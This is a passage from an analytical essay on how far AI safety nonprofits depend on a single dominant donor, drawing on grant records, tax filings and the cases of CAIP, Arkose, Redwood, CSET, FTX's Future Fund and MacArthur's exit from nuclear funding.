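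The former employee also came to put more of the blame on CAIP itself. Several people who knew the funders told him that its shortcomings mattered more than any general reluctance to fund advocacy. They most often mentioned that CAIP had hired too quickly, which left some people in jobs that didn't suit them and the group short of technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission, and two members of the founding team left early. Green-Lowe's account is consistent with this. He says that most of the original volunteers quit soon after the first professionals arrived, and that until October 2024 he was running the staff and writing the model bill and every grant application himself.

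Thomas Larsen, CAIP's co-founder and first chief executive, left in the spring of 2024. By Green-Lowe's account, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and thought CAIP was too weak to succeed in the time left. A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal guessed that donors had given so easily because they knew and trusted Larsen, and Green-Lowe agreed that funders had given his departure far too much weight. His exit may have hurt CAIP's reputation, but it did not immediately put off every funder, since SFF recommended its grant in the second half of 2024.

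Another reader, who works in government relations, pointed to hostile press coverage, such as articles in Politico, that tied advocacy groups to their funders. This coverage could have made well-known donors more cautious about federal policy work, whatever they thought of CAIP. That explanation fits Moskovitz's general dislike of being held responsible for his grantees, but the reader did not know whether the coverage had influenced any of CAIP's funders.

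### Eight refusals or fewer?

How strongly eight refusals count against a group depends on whether the eight funders judged it separately. Suppose CAIP was a sound group and each funder had an even chance of turning such a group down. If the funders decided independently, all eight would refuse only once in 256 cases, but if they all relied on the same well-connected person's opinion in Washington, that would happen half the time.

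CAIP's potential funders relied on other people's opinions. One SFF evaluator told Green-Lowe that he wasn't a Washington insider and was mostly deferring to people who were. Macroscopic refused after consulting some of its grantmaking advisers. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had worked at CAIP until February 2024 and considered political advocacy unpromising in general. These people may well have known things about CAIP that Green-Lowe didn't, but the eight refusals probably represent fewer than eight separate judgments.

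There is less evidence that the others were copying Open Philanthropy. In the messages Green-Lowe published, no funder cites its decision as a reason. Several funders on his list were also unlikely to follow its lead, since Manifund had never received its money and MIRI had gone years without a new grant from it. When the Long-Term Future Fund sent CAIP a form rejection in March 2024, the refusal didn't spread. Other donors were still giving large sums at the time, and SFF made its grant months later.

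Small donors, however, did treat the refusals as a warning. One researcher who read the appeal wrote that he would be quite hesitant to give to a group that all the major funders had passed over, because funders often know of problems that they have strong reasons not to make public. Green-Lowe, who still didn't know why they had refused, could not reassure him. So even if each large funder decided independently, their refusals together made it harder for CAIP to replace their money with small gifts.

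Open Philanthropy was one of several funders that could have saved CAIP. Another $1.6 million would have been about 0.4% of what Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety in 2025, according to Manifund's list, 3% of Longview's total and 5% of Macroscopic's. CAIP would have survived the year if any one of the three had paid that amount in time. Open Philanthropy's refusal therefore caused CAIP to close only in the same sense that Longview's and Macroscopic's did.

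### Arkose

Arkose tried to interest experienced machine-learning researchers and engineers in AI safety. Its staff emailed authors whose work had been accepted at leading conferences, talked to those who replied, and introduced them to people already in the field. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 professionals. About half gave feedback right afterward, and 78% of them, about 126 people, said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Those who found the call useful may have been more likely to give feedback.

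Arkose spent its last year applying to all the major funders of this kind of work, which must have included Open Philanthropy, and to several smaller ones. It got very little feedback, and often none, so its staff could only guess at what was wrong. They suspected that funders feared a call that went badly would put a senior researcher off AI safety for good. With little money left, they closed Arkose rather than redesign the program without knowing what funders wanted.

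Arkose's earlier money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which its founder, Vael Gates, named as its funder in Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*. A later appeal by Arkose lists $683,000 from SFF in mid-2023 and a $10,000 advance after that, and nothing from Open Philanthropy. The $683,000 came from a round whose two funders were Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, according to SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). At about $25,000 a month, it was enough for a little over two years.

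Arkose's closure is therefore poor evidence that groups close when Open Philanthropy stops funding them, because Open Philanthropy had apparently never funded Arkose. Arkose depended on SFF, and Open Philanthropy was the rich alternative that might have stepped in. SFF provided only a few percent of the field's money, but a group can depend as much on a small funder as on a dominant one.

In its final appeal, Arkose asked for $200,000, which together with its remaining money would have paid for another year. Coefficient Giving committed $350 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, so a lack of money in the field cannot explain the refusals. Several funders told Arkose that it fell just short of their bar, which suggests that they thought other projects were better.

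Nearly meeting every funder's standard did not help a group. If five funders each value a group at 95% of what they require, it gets nothing, while a group that four dislike and one loves may get all it needs. Small donors could not easily fill the gap either. Arkose set up its appeal to refund donors if it raised less than the full $200,000. One person was interested in pledging $8,000 if the total came close, but Arkose would have needed 25 such donors.

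Like CAIP, Arkose had changed leaders before its funding ran out. Gates became an adviser in 2024, and Victoria Brook took over the calls. People rated her calls about as highly as Gates's, but the share of researchers who responded to cold emails dropped from 2.9% to 1.7%. Arkose said this was because it had already written to the most promising people and because Brook's British time zone was inconvenient for Americans. Funders may have had doubts about a new director or about how many researchers were left to contact, but if so, they didn't tell her.

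Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programs, had a similar complaint. It wrote that it had needed to raise money at the last minute partly because Open Philanthropy had engaged so little with its grants, leaving Apart no chance to respond to the funder's doubts. Funders have good reasons to keep quiet, including a lack of time and a wish not to damage a group in public. But a group that doesn't know why it was refused can't fix the problem or tell other donors why the refusal shouldn't worry them.

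### Groups that carried on with other money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published a combined list of its own and Lightspeed's grants in late 2023, and another list for its 2024 round. The table shows the grants these lists include for CAIP, Arkose and several groups that are still running. SFF lists most but not all of its grants, so a dash doesn't prove that a group got nothing.

| Group | Late 2023 | 2024 |
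|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | $1,146,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 | $1,621,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | – | $288,000 |
| Manifund | – | $90,000 |
| Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on AI | $89,000 | – |
| PauseAI | $20,000 | – |
| Arkose | – | – |
| ControlAI | – | – |
| AI Safety Camp | – | – |

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety large grants in 2022 and 2023. That support had ended by late 2024, and it isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy refused to renew it or the center stopped asking. SFF gave the center and its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, about $4.3 million in the two rounds in the table. Like MIRI and Lightcone, the center is a group that Open Philanthropy helped to build and other donors helped to sustain.

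CAIP had access to the same replacement funder, but SFF's evaluators were much less enthusiastic about CAIP. In 2024 they recommended more than five times as much for the Action Fund as for CAIP, although both lobbied Congress. The Action Fund also got $1.12 million of its grant as an advance, compared with $10,000 for CAIP. For a group with a month or two of cash, getting the money early can matter as much as the amount. Tallinn's willingness to fund lobbying therefore made him a substitute for Open Philanthropy at the Action Fund but not at CAIP.

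As of late 2024, Manifund had never received money from Open Philanthropy, according to one of its people. He thought Open Philanthropy had at first found Manifund too hard to assess. He speculated that Open Philanthropy later saw it as too great a risk to its reputation because of the speakers invited to Manifest, a related conference. He didn't mention a formal refusal, so Manifund may never have applied. Manifund passes on other donors' money and has modest costs of its own, so a $90,000 grant covers much more of those costs than it would at a group like CAIP.

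The campaign to pause AI development has survived on even less money. Tallinn paid for the grants to PauseAI and to Elmore in the table, which together would have kept CAIP open for about 25 days. Despite Coefficient Giving's refusal, Elmore's PauseAI US had more than 15 local groups by the summer of 2025 and had held over 100 meetings with policymakers. It relied heavily on volunteers, who don't have to be laid off when a grant falls through. Moskovitz's own grant to PauseAI Global came only in 2026, long after the campaign had shown that it could continue without his money.

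ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, and AI Safety Camp, which organizes part-time research projects, appear on neither list, so they probably didn't rely on SFF's grants in these two rounds to keep operating. But their absence from the lists doesn't show who funded them or whether Open Philanthropy had turned them down, so neither group is good evidence about the effect of a refusal.

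One very rich supporter can keep a nonprofit going whatever other funders think of it. The Future of Life Institute received a very large grant from Vitalik Buterin, who also helped Lightcone, and by 2025 the institute no longer seemed to be raising much money. It could have carried on even if the eight funders that refused CAIP had refused it too. CAIP's individual donors were generous in 2024, but none was both rich and committed enough to pay for it alone when the others stopped.

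Open Philanthropy sometimes refuses a project before an organization exists. A senior director at the Brookings Institution, a large think tank in Washington, wanted to start a project on public communication about AI safety. He had more than 15 years of experience in advocacy and negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks before it turned him down without a detailed explanation. CAIP and Arkose left a record of what they did with their donors' money, but a founder who gives up after such a refusal leaves no accounts, former staff or closing announcement, even if Open Philanthropy's decision was the only reason the project never began.

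## What can a group's survival or closure prove?

MIRI and Lightcone survived the loss of Open Philanthropy's money, while CAIP and Arkose closed after failing to get it. Counting how many such groups survive without the dominant donor could make that donor look far more or far less important than it is, because funders choose which groups to drop, some groups close without telling anyone, and others operate for years on money left over from a former donor.

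### Funders choose whom to refuse

Funders mostly refuse the groups they think are worse, and worse groups are more likely to close anyway. CAIP, for example, had hired too quickly and lost two members of its founding team early, and these problems might have forced it to close even with a large grant.

Suppose 100 new groups, half strong and half weak, apply to one funder. The funder judges them fairly well, so it supports 40 of the strong groups and 10 of the weak ones. For every group, a refusal raises the chance of closing within three years by 10 percentage points.

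| Applicants | Funded | Funded groups that close | Refused | Refused groups that close | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10 | 2 (20%) | 10 points |
| 50 weak | 10 | 6 (60%) | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 points |
| All 100 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 40 points |

The refusals caused only five of the 50 refused groups to close, since 25 of those that closed would have done so even with a grant. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the refusals caused 20 closures. The difference comes from the funder's skill in choosing groups, so the better a funder chooses, the more indispensable its money looks.

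Comparing strong groups only with other strong groups would give the right answer, but outsiders rarely know which groups are strong. The best information about that is often in the funder's private notes.

A funder's choices can also hide its importance. When Open Philanthropy paused most of its grants for protecting humanity's long-term future in November 2022, it kept making grants where its core grantees would otherwise have faced serious disruption. A funder that does this withholds money mainly from groups that can manage without it. If those groups survive, the funder will seem less necessary to the groups it protected than it really is.

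Some closures have little to do with either quality or money. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 because its managers had decided to step back, and *Closing the LTFF* mentions that they still had money left. AI Safety Support, a small nonprofit that helped people working in the field, closed only partly for lack of money. According to *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, it ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. A few days after announcing the closure, the person running it learned that the fund had delayed because it was short of money itself, and that it would already have rejected a weak application. But that person was also burned out and no longer wanted to run the group even with full funding, so a grant alone would not have kept it open.

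### Closures that leave no trace

Arkose publicly explained its closure. Other groups can close without an announcement, and a researcher studying the field two years later may never learn that they existed.

In the invented example, suppose the researcher can find all 50 funded groups, because the funder lists its grants, and all 20 refused groups that are still open. But only six of the 30 refused groups that closed left a public record. She would find that six of 26 refused groups had closed, or 23%, compared with 20% of funded groups. The apparent effect of a refusal would fall from 40 percentage points to 3, although the true effect is still 10.

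Her count also leaves out projects that never began, such as the one that the Brookings director hoped to start.

### Living on what the donor left

MIRI could go years without a fundraiser because it had savings. Reserves can make a group look independent when it isn't. For example, a lab might receive $2.4 million a year from one donor and spend $2 million. After five years it would have saved $2 million. If the donor then left, the lab could run for a year with no income. Anyone who checked on it after 11 months would find it still open, even though nobody had replaced any of the lost money.

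A donor can also help a group build a reputation that attracts other funders. When SFF's evaluators supported the Center for AI Safety in 2024, they were judging a record that Open Philanthropy's grants had helped to build. Their support is therefore weak evidence that SFF would have given the same amount two years earlier, when the center had accomplished much less.

The problem is worse for claims about founding. A lab that loses its donor after ten years has trained staff, published research and people who will vouch for it. Its founder had none of these when she first asked for money, so the lab's survival is almost no evidence that it would have opened without the donor.

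The donor may also come back. Lightcone counts as a survivor of Good Ventures' exit, but Moskovitz gave it $3.0 million through SFF in 2026. Someone who looked only at grants from Coefficient Giving would conclude that Lightcone had survived without his money.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A better test is a case where the money disappeared for reasons unrelated to the groups that received it. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, provided one. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for work on AI.

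The final total is uncertain. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by September 1. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds more than $50 million promised by regrantors, outsiders who were given budgets to spend by the fund. Its total may count some money twice, because the June total had included regrants.

An estimate from the fund's grant records puts its AI safety funding at about $32 million between February and August 2022. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times figure of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 organizations connected with AI. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, and the rest roughly matches the $32 million estimate. That estimate is twice what SFF gave to all causes that year.

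Most of the recipients were small. By June, regrantors had made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants, and those 60 averaged about $180,000. The collapse therefore provides evidence mainly about what happens when individuals and young projects lose a donor, and less about what happens to a lab with a $10 million budget.

On November 11, 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably not honor its commitments, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). Groups that had already received money worried that the bankruptcy estate might demand it back.

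#### Who stepped in

Open Philanthropy invited applications from the fund's grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around these causes. It said it would judge applications by its usual standards but give some weight to stability and continuity. It expected to reject some of them, possibly a large share, and it did not offer to cover grantees who had to repay FTX's money. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 in grants to individuals whose career plans the collapse had disrupted. That figure excludes grants to organizations, which are listed among its ordinary grants, so its total emergency help was probably larger.

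Longterm Wiki attributes Open Philanthropy's pause partly to the collapse and partly to a fall in the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The fall left the most likely rescuer with less money shortly before so many groups needed help.

Tallinn doubled the budgets for the Speculation Grants run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). At least one person familiar with SFF understood this as an advance on its next round, which would mean the groups got money sooner but SFF gave no more overall. *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* describes about 20 people with a combined budget of roughly $10 million, up from $4 million when the program began. SFF funds charities and projects hosted by charities, so many people who had relied on a personal grant from a regrantor could not apply directly.

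#### Who could manage without the money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation. It decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and set it aside. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) calls this a particularly easy decision because the center had spent little of the grant and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. ARC recognized that the choice was harder for groups that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. By 2024, ARC had returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs.

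Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, had no such supporters. He told Reuters that he had to drop out when his FTX funding fell through. The same event was only an inconvenience for an organization with several donors, although the organization needed far more money than he did.

Even here, it is easy to blame the wrong cause. In January 2023, Lightcone announced that it would close its shared offices in Berkeley, which cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors. Its leaders said at the time that they were doing so because they had lost trust in the movement the offices served, though one might guess from the dates alone that Lightcone could no longer afford the offices. They had begun to doubt the movement before the collapse, which made their doubts much stronger.

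Besides reducing the money available, the collapse frightened people who had already received grants, damaged effective altruism's reputation and made some people question their work. A project that ended in 2023 could have ended for any of these reasons.

Comparing grantees who had received all their money by the summer with those still waiting for it in November would avoid part of the problem. Both groups had convinced the same fund, and the payment date probably had little to do with their quality. If the second group closed much more often, lost money would be the most likely explanation. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the evidence is mostly individual stories.

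When FTX's grantees lost their funding, they could turn to Open Philanthropy, the richest funder in the field. If Good Ventures left, its grantees would have to turn to much smaller donors. Even if many FTX grantees survived, that would be limited evidence that Good Ventures' grantees would too.

The largest loss may have been money that no group had yet received. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that the collapse reduced expected future giving across all causes by several hundred million dollars a year. Most of the projects this money would have started have no name, so nobody can count them as closures.

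#### Lighthaven

Lighthaven, Lightcone's event campus, may exist because of FTX, even though it outlived the company. Lightcone bought the site, an old hotel, with a $20 million mortgage from Tallinn. About $3.5 million of that was for renovations, so the mortgage seems to have covered the entire $16.5 million purchase price.

Habryka put the total cost of renovations at $7 million to $8 million, including $1.2 million for a neighboring property. Apart from what Tallinn lent, the money came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy rather than FTX.

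Yet Habryka guessed that nobody would have funded the campus in advance if FTX had not existed, because funders would have been far less willing to take risks. With hindsight, he thought it would have been a good project even without FTX. He roughly estimated that it had cost about $2.5 million more than continuing to rent offices, and that rising property values had probably recovered some of that.

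If he is right, Lighthaven would not have been founded without FTX, even though Tallinn, SFF and Open Philanthropy paid most of the visible costs. Yet FTX would seem hardly to have mattered if we judged its role by its share of the funding or by the campus's survival after FTX collapsed. His claim is a guess about how willing other people were to take risks during a boom, and it would be hard to check, but it shows how badly both measures can mislead us about who caused something to begin.

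### The MacArthur Foundation leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, gave its grantees much more warning. It had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s and announced in February 2021 that it would stop. Its last program in the field, worth $30 million over three years, ended in December 2023.

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, with nearly a third, about $15 million, coming from MacArthur. Others put the loss of MacArthur's money closer to half of the field's philanthropic funding. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* lists $100 million between 2015 and 2020, which is consistent with Toma's annual figure for MacArthur.

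MacArthur's goal was to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate stockpiles by 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, MacArthur left because its board saw "no longer a line of sight" to that goal, even though it saw considerable evidence of its grantees' impact. The association was a grantee, so it had reason to stress the praise, but it was relaying MacArthur's own announcement.

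This makes the exit a better test than an ordinary refusal, since MacArthur left the whole field instead of dropping only its weakest groups. The test is still imperfect, because other funders could have taken the decision as a sign that nuclear security was hopeless. A donor that leaves because of its own finances sends no such signal.

MacArthur also tried to limit the harm from its withdrawal. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* describes transitional funding for existing work and talks with potential new donors. The final program paid out about $10 million a year, a third less than before, and then the funding stopped.

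Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security, through a program co-led by Carl Robichaud, who had run similar grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation. Toma therefore expected the field's total funding to change little until 2024, then fall short by about $5 million a year. If Longview gave as much as planned, it replaced two thirds of MacArthur's usual giving.

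But some of Longview's money for nuclear work came from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed five months after Toma published her forecast. A group that turned to Longview after losing MacArthur was relying in part on another donor that was about to disappear. A second funder with its own name and staff offers less protection than it seems to if it depends on a third party's money.

Toma also warned that the total understated the danger, because MacArthur had supported several organizations that had few other major funders. She predicted a massive and possibly irreversible loss of experts. A field can lose its best people while most of its organizations stay open, so a count of closures would miss much of this harm too.

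The available evidence on what followed comes mostly from grantees. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* looked at four fields MacArthur was leaving and found that the nuclear groups faced the most serious trouble, because their field had so few funders. Grantees said MacArthur's staff had helped them find other funding. We can't tell from this how many of the 87 organizations MacArthur had supported since 2014 would have closed with less warning.

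Toma, who had once shut down an organization herself, did not regard every closure as a failure. She wrote that some funders remain a group's only donor for years out of habit or loyalty, keeping it on "philanthropic life-support" without giving it enough to do its work well. The long survival of such a group shows little about its quality.

The loss of Good Ventures would probably be much harder to absorb than MacArthur's exit. MacArthur supplied about a third of its field's private money and gave nearly three years' notice. Coefficient Giving's share of its field in 2025 was more than twice as large, and the grantees that Good Ventures dropped in 2024 had far less time to prepare.

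### Applicants just above and below the line

Research grants allow a test with many more cases. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, scores each proposal and mostly funds those that score better than a cut-off. Scientists who barely miss the cut-off are probably about as good as those who barely pass, so later differences between the two groups are likely to come from the grant.

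Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made this comparison in 2011, using the fact that the cut-off varied in practice. They found that a grant led to only about one additional publication over the next five years. Their explanation was that many scientists who missed out found money elsewhere. If so, NIH was paying for a good deal of research that somebody else would have funded.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won a standard NIH grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average, and 623 who had narrowly missed one. Those who missed got no more money from other agencies around the world than the winners did, and they got significantly less from the US National Science Foundation in the first five years.

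Yet over those five years the near misses received only $0.29 million less from NIH itself, less than a quarter of one grant, and after that the difference disappeared. Presumably many of them applied again and won, so the money that replaced the lost grant often came from NIH too. Recovering from a refusal in this way doesn't show that a scientist can do without the funder.

Others did not recover. Wang and colleagues estimated that a near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points, or about one scientist in eight. Those who stayed did better than the winners in the first five years, when 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

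One possible reason is that the refusal had driven out the weaker scientists. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed enough of the least successful winners to make the dropout rates equal, and the near misses still performed better. They concluded that the setback had probably improved the work of those who persevered. So a group that thrives after a refusal may have done so because it never needed the money, or because losing the money forced it to change.

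The British lottery study made a similar comparison among charities and found only a small difference in survival. Neither study applies directly to AI safety. Most NIH applicants have a university post that keeps paying them, or at least gives them a place to work, while they reapply, but a nonprofit with eight employees and two months of cash cannot wait for the next grant round.

These comparisons also provide no evidence about applicants far from the cut-off. Redwood Research is presumably well above Coefficient Giving's bar. Other funders might be keener to rescue it than a borderline group, but they would also have to find far more money. And each comparison involves a single refusal while the funder keeps funding everyone else, so it can't show what would happen if the funder left altogether. The FTX and MacArthur cases are messier but closer to that situation.

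### What a study of AI safety applicants would need

A similar study would need a list of everyone who applied to a funder, with the ratings staff gave them before deciding. Public grant lists include only successful applicants. Rejected groups may not want to be named, so the funder would probably have to share its records with outside researchers in confidence.

The Future Fund could have supplied an unusually large sample, but it collapsed less than five months after its first progress report. It had received more than 1,700 applications through its open call and funded 69 of them. One reader of the report suggested that, after a few years, the fund assess the applicants it had rejected as well as those it had funded. The fund was open to experiments, and had partly randomized which outsiders got their own budgets and which could only recommend grants.

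Other records may still be usable:

- SFF could use the ratings from its S-process to identify groups that narrowly missed a grant.
- The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another. If the applicants were of similar quality, some who failed in the first round would have succeeded in the second. The fund also published anonymized descriptions of proposals that it had narrowly rejected.
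- Open Philanthropy set a new bar when it ended its pause, so it may have refused groups in 2023 that it would have funded in 2021. But FTX's money had vanished in the meantime, and a refused group in 2023 would have had fewer places to turn.

Researchers would have to follow the applicants for three or four years, long enough for most reserves to run out. They would need to know each applicant's savings at the time of the decision, its later income from every donor, and whether the original funder had resumed funding it through another channel. To learn about founding, they would also have to trace people who applied without an existing organization and find out whether those people started anything, and when.

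The hardest requirement to meet is the number of groups. Suppose 20% of borderline groups close if they get a grant and 30% close if they don't. A study would need about 290 groups on each side of the funding line to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. SFF's whole 2026 panel had just over 200 applications, and perhaps 30 on each side would be close enough to the line to compare. With 30 per side, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in closures from 20% to about 53%.

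A funder could make the comparison cleaner by drawing lots among borderline applicants, since only chance would then separate the winners from the losers. The sample would still be small. If several funders pooled their borderline cases over five years and reached 150 winners and 150 losers, they could detect a rise from 20% to about 34%, but would probably miss a rise of 10 percentage points.

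## How can one judge a particular organization?

AI safety has too few nonprofits for a statistical test like the one economists ran on NIH applicants. Judging whether a particular nonprofit exists because of one donor therefore requires working through its history, which takes about seven steps.

1. Fix the claim. It may be about share, founding, survival, scale or direction, and each needs its own evidence. Then choose the date of the imagined refusal. "Would this lab have opened if Good Ventures had said no in January 2019?" has an answer, even if nobody can be sure of it.

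2. Date the donor's first grants against the founding. Grant databases give award dates, but one entry can cover several grants. Open Philanthropy describes its first $9.42 million to Redwood Research as four grants, and Longterm Wiki dates them all to November 2021. Young projects may also have no accounts of their own. SFF paid several of its 2025 grants to Ashgro, a charity that hosts small projects, so those projects' money shows up in Ashgro's tax filing.

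3. Work out the donor's share of income for each year. Tax filings give the total, but the public copies usually leave out donors' names. Coefficient Giving's public database omits some grants, as Manifund warns, and not every grant in it is Good Ventures' money. The best source is a group that publishes its own list. Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more. It shows $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million, three-year renewal that Coefficient Giving announced. Anyone who took these for two separate grants would count the first year twice.

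4. List the other donors who could have paid at that date. Today's list is no help for a group that opened in 2019, when SFF gave away $2 million in total.

5. Judge those donors' willingness from what they were funding at the time. Rejected applications would be better evidence, but few people publish them. A founder whose first application succeeded has no rejections to show, and that doesn't mean other donors would have said yes.

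6. Ask what the founders would have done instead. Useful facts include what jobs they could have taken and whether they had already started work unpaid. Most of this comes from founders' own accounts, which may be colored by gratitude or by a wish to look independent. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as a supporter alongside Coefficient Giving. That center got most of its own money from Open Philanthropy, so the same fortune may be behind two names on the list.

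7. Give a probability to each of four outcomes that don't overlap. The group is "never founded" if nothing comparable opens within five years, and "founded later" if it opens more than a year late. It is "founded smaller" if it opens within a year on less than half the planned budget. Anything else counts as "little changed".

### Redwood Research's missing revenue

An accurate tax filing can still mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reported that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and took the drop as a sign that the lab's funding was fragile. The filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* confirm both figures.

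| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,900,000 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $11,974,000 | $12,759,191 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $9,398,000 | $12,590,834 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $2,922,498 | $6,497,522 |

Accounting rules alone can produce a drop like this. An American nonprofit that follows standard accounting counts an unconditional promise of money as income in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives later. Suppose a donor promises a lab $9 million over three years, starting in 2022. The lab's accounts will show $9 million of income from the grant in 2022 and none in 2023 or 2024, although the lab receives $3 million each year. If each payment depends on the lab meeting a target, the lab counts the money only as it meets the targets, and the same grant may appear as $3 million a year.

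Redwood's filings show that it received money well before spending it, though not how much of its income came as multi-year promises. In 2021 it received almost six times as much in contributions as it spent. Over the four years, it took in an average of $8.8 million a year and spent $7.7 million. It entered 2024 with $8.3 million, enough for almost three years at that year's rate of spending. Donors may have turned Redwood down in 2024, or it may not have asked them for money.

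The essay also reported that Redwood's assets had dropped from $12 million to $6.5 million. Its total assets did fall by that much between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, but about two thirds of the drop matched a fall in what Redwood owed, from $3.7 million to $63,000. Its net assets fell by only $1.8 million, which is $1.1 million less than the $2.9 million loss it reported for the year. The difference must come from something the form excludes from revenue, such as a rise in the value of investments or a correction to earlier accounts.

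Redwood's spending fell by more than three quarters in 2024, probably in large part because Constellation's costs moved to another set of accounts. Constellation is a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley that Redwood had been running. Redwood's 2022 filing lists Constellation's head of operations among the best-paid staff, and in 2023 a related organization was paying part of several managers' salaries. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that the lab was collapsing, though several researchers also left in 2023.

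The dominant donor later returned. In 2025 Good Ventures listed a $1.1 million grant to Redwood, but it was for collaborations with outside researchers and so did little to replace general support. The $36.6 million grant that TNW described followed in November 2025, and it is more than all the contributions in the table. If Redwood counts both grants in full in 2025, its filing for that year will show about $38 million from this one source, and a later filing may appear to show another collapse.

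The same filings complicate the claim that Redwood owes its founding to Open Philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Open Philanthropy's past grants to Redwood at about $25 million, or roughly 70% of the contributions in the table. But if Redwood counted all of Open Philanthropy's $9.42 million in 2021, other donors gave it about $4.5 million that year, nearly twice what it spent. So if those donors would still have given, Redwood could have paid for its first year without Open Philanthropy, but not for 2022.

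It is uncertain whether Redwood's other donors would still have given without Open Philanthropy. Redwood's 2021 filing lists Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, as treasurer. Other donors may have taken his presence as an endorsement, and he may have helped shape the lab in ways that grant records don't show.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

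The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the US government on AI and other new technologies. The claim to test is that CSET would not have been founded if Good Ventures had refused to fund it in January 2019.

The dates favor the claim that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) exists because of one donor. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years, made in January 2019 "to launch" the center. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes the think tank as "incubated" by that grant. Unlike MIRI, CSET did not operate on other donors' money before then.

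Open Philanthropy's share of CSET's funding is high but hard to pin down, because CSET belongs to a university and doesn't file its own tax return. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August, bringing its total to $101.9 million. CSET announced in 2021 that its main funder was increasing its grant by $42 million, bringing CSET's total funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. That increase is about $3 million larger than the August grant Open Philanthropy reported. CSET's total may also include other donors, so these figures don't support an exact percentage.

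The grants' terms also overlap. Dividing each grant by its length in years and adding the amounts for 2022 gives about $24 million, while spreading the $101.9 million over the seven years that CSET mentions gives less than $15 million a year.

Within three years, CSET also had support from the Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown itself, but Open Philanthropy was still by far its largest funder. This later support is weak evidence that CSET could have been founded without Open Philanthropy, since a center with 50 staff and 120 published reports is much easier to fund than a plan.

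#### Who else could have paid in 2019?

CSET's plan called for $11 million a year. SFF's entire giving in 2019 would have covered about two months of that, and the Long-Term Future Fund made only small grants. No other funder that specialized in AI safety could have launched CSET at close to its planned size.

Donors interested in technology and national security are more plausible. In 2014 Hewlett gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for work on cybersecurity policy. One such grant, spread over five years, would have paid for a center just over a quarter of CSET's planned size. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, could have paid for all of CSET. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, on which CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, also served. In 2021 Schmidt backed his own new think tank on technology and national security, so he was willing to fund this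 kind of institution by then, but he might not have done so two years earlier.

A different donor might also have wanted different work. Open Philanthropy worried that Washington equated technological superiority with security and paid too little attention to accidents and arms races. If another donor had funded CSET, it could have had the same name and staff but put more weight on competing with China.

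#### What would the founders have done?

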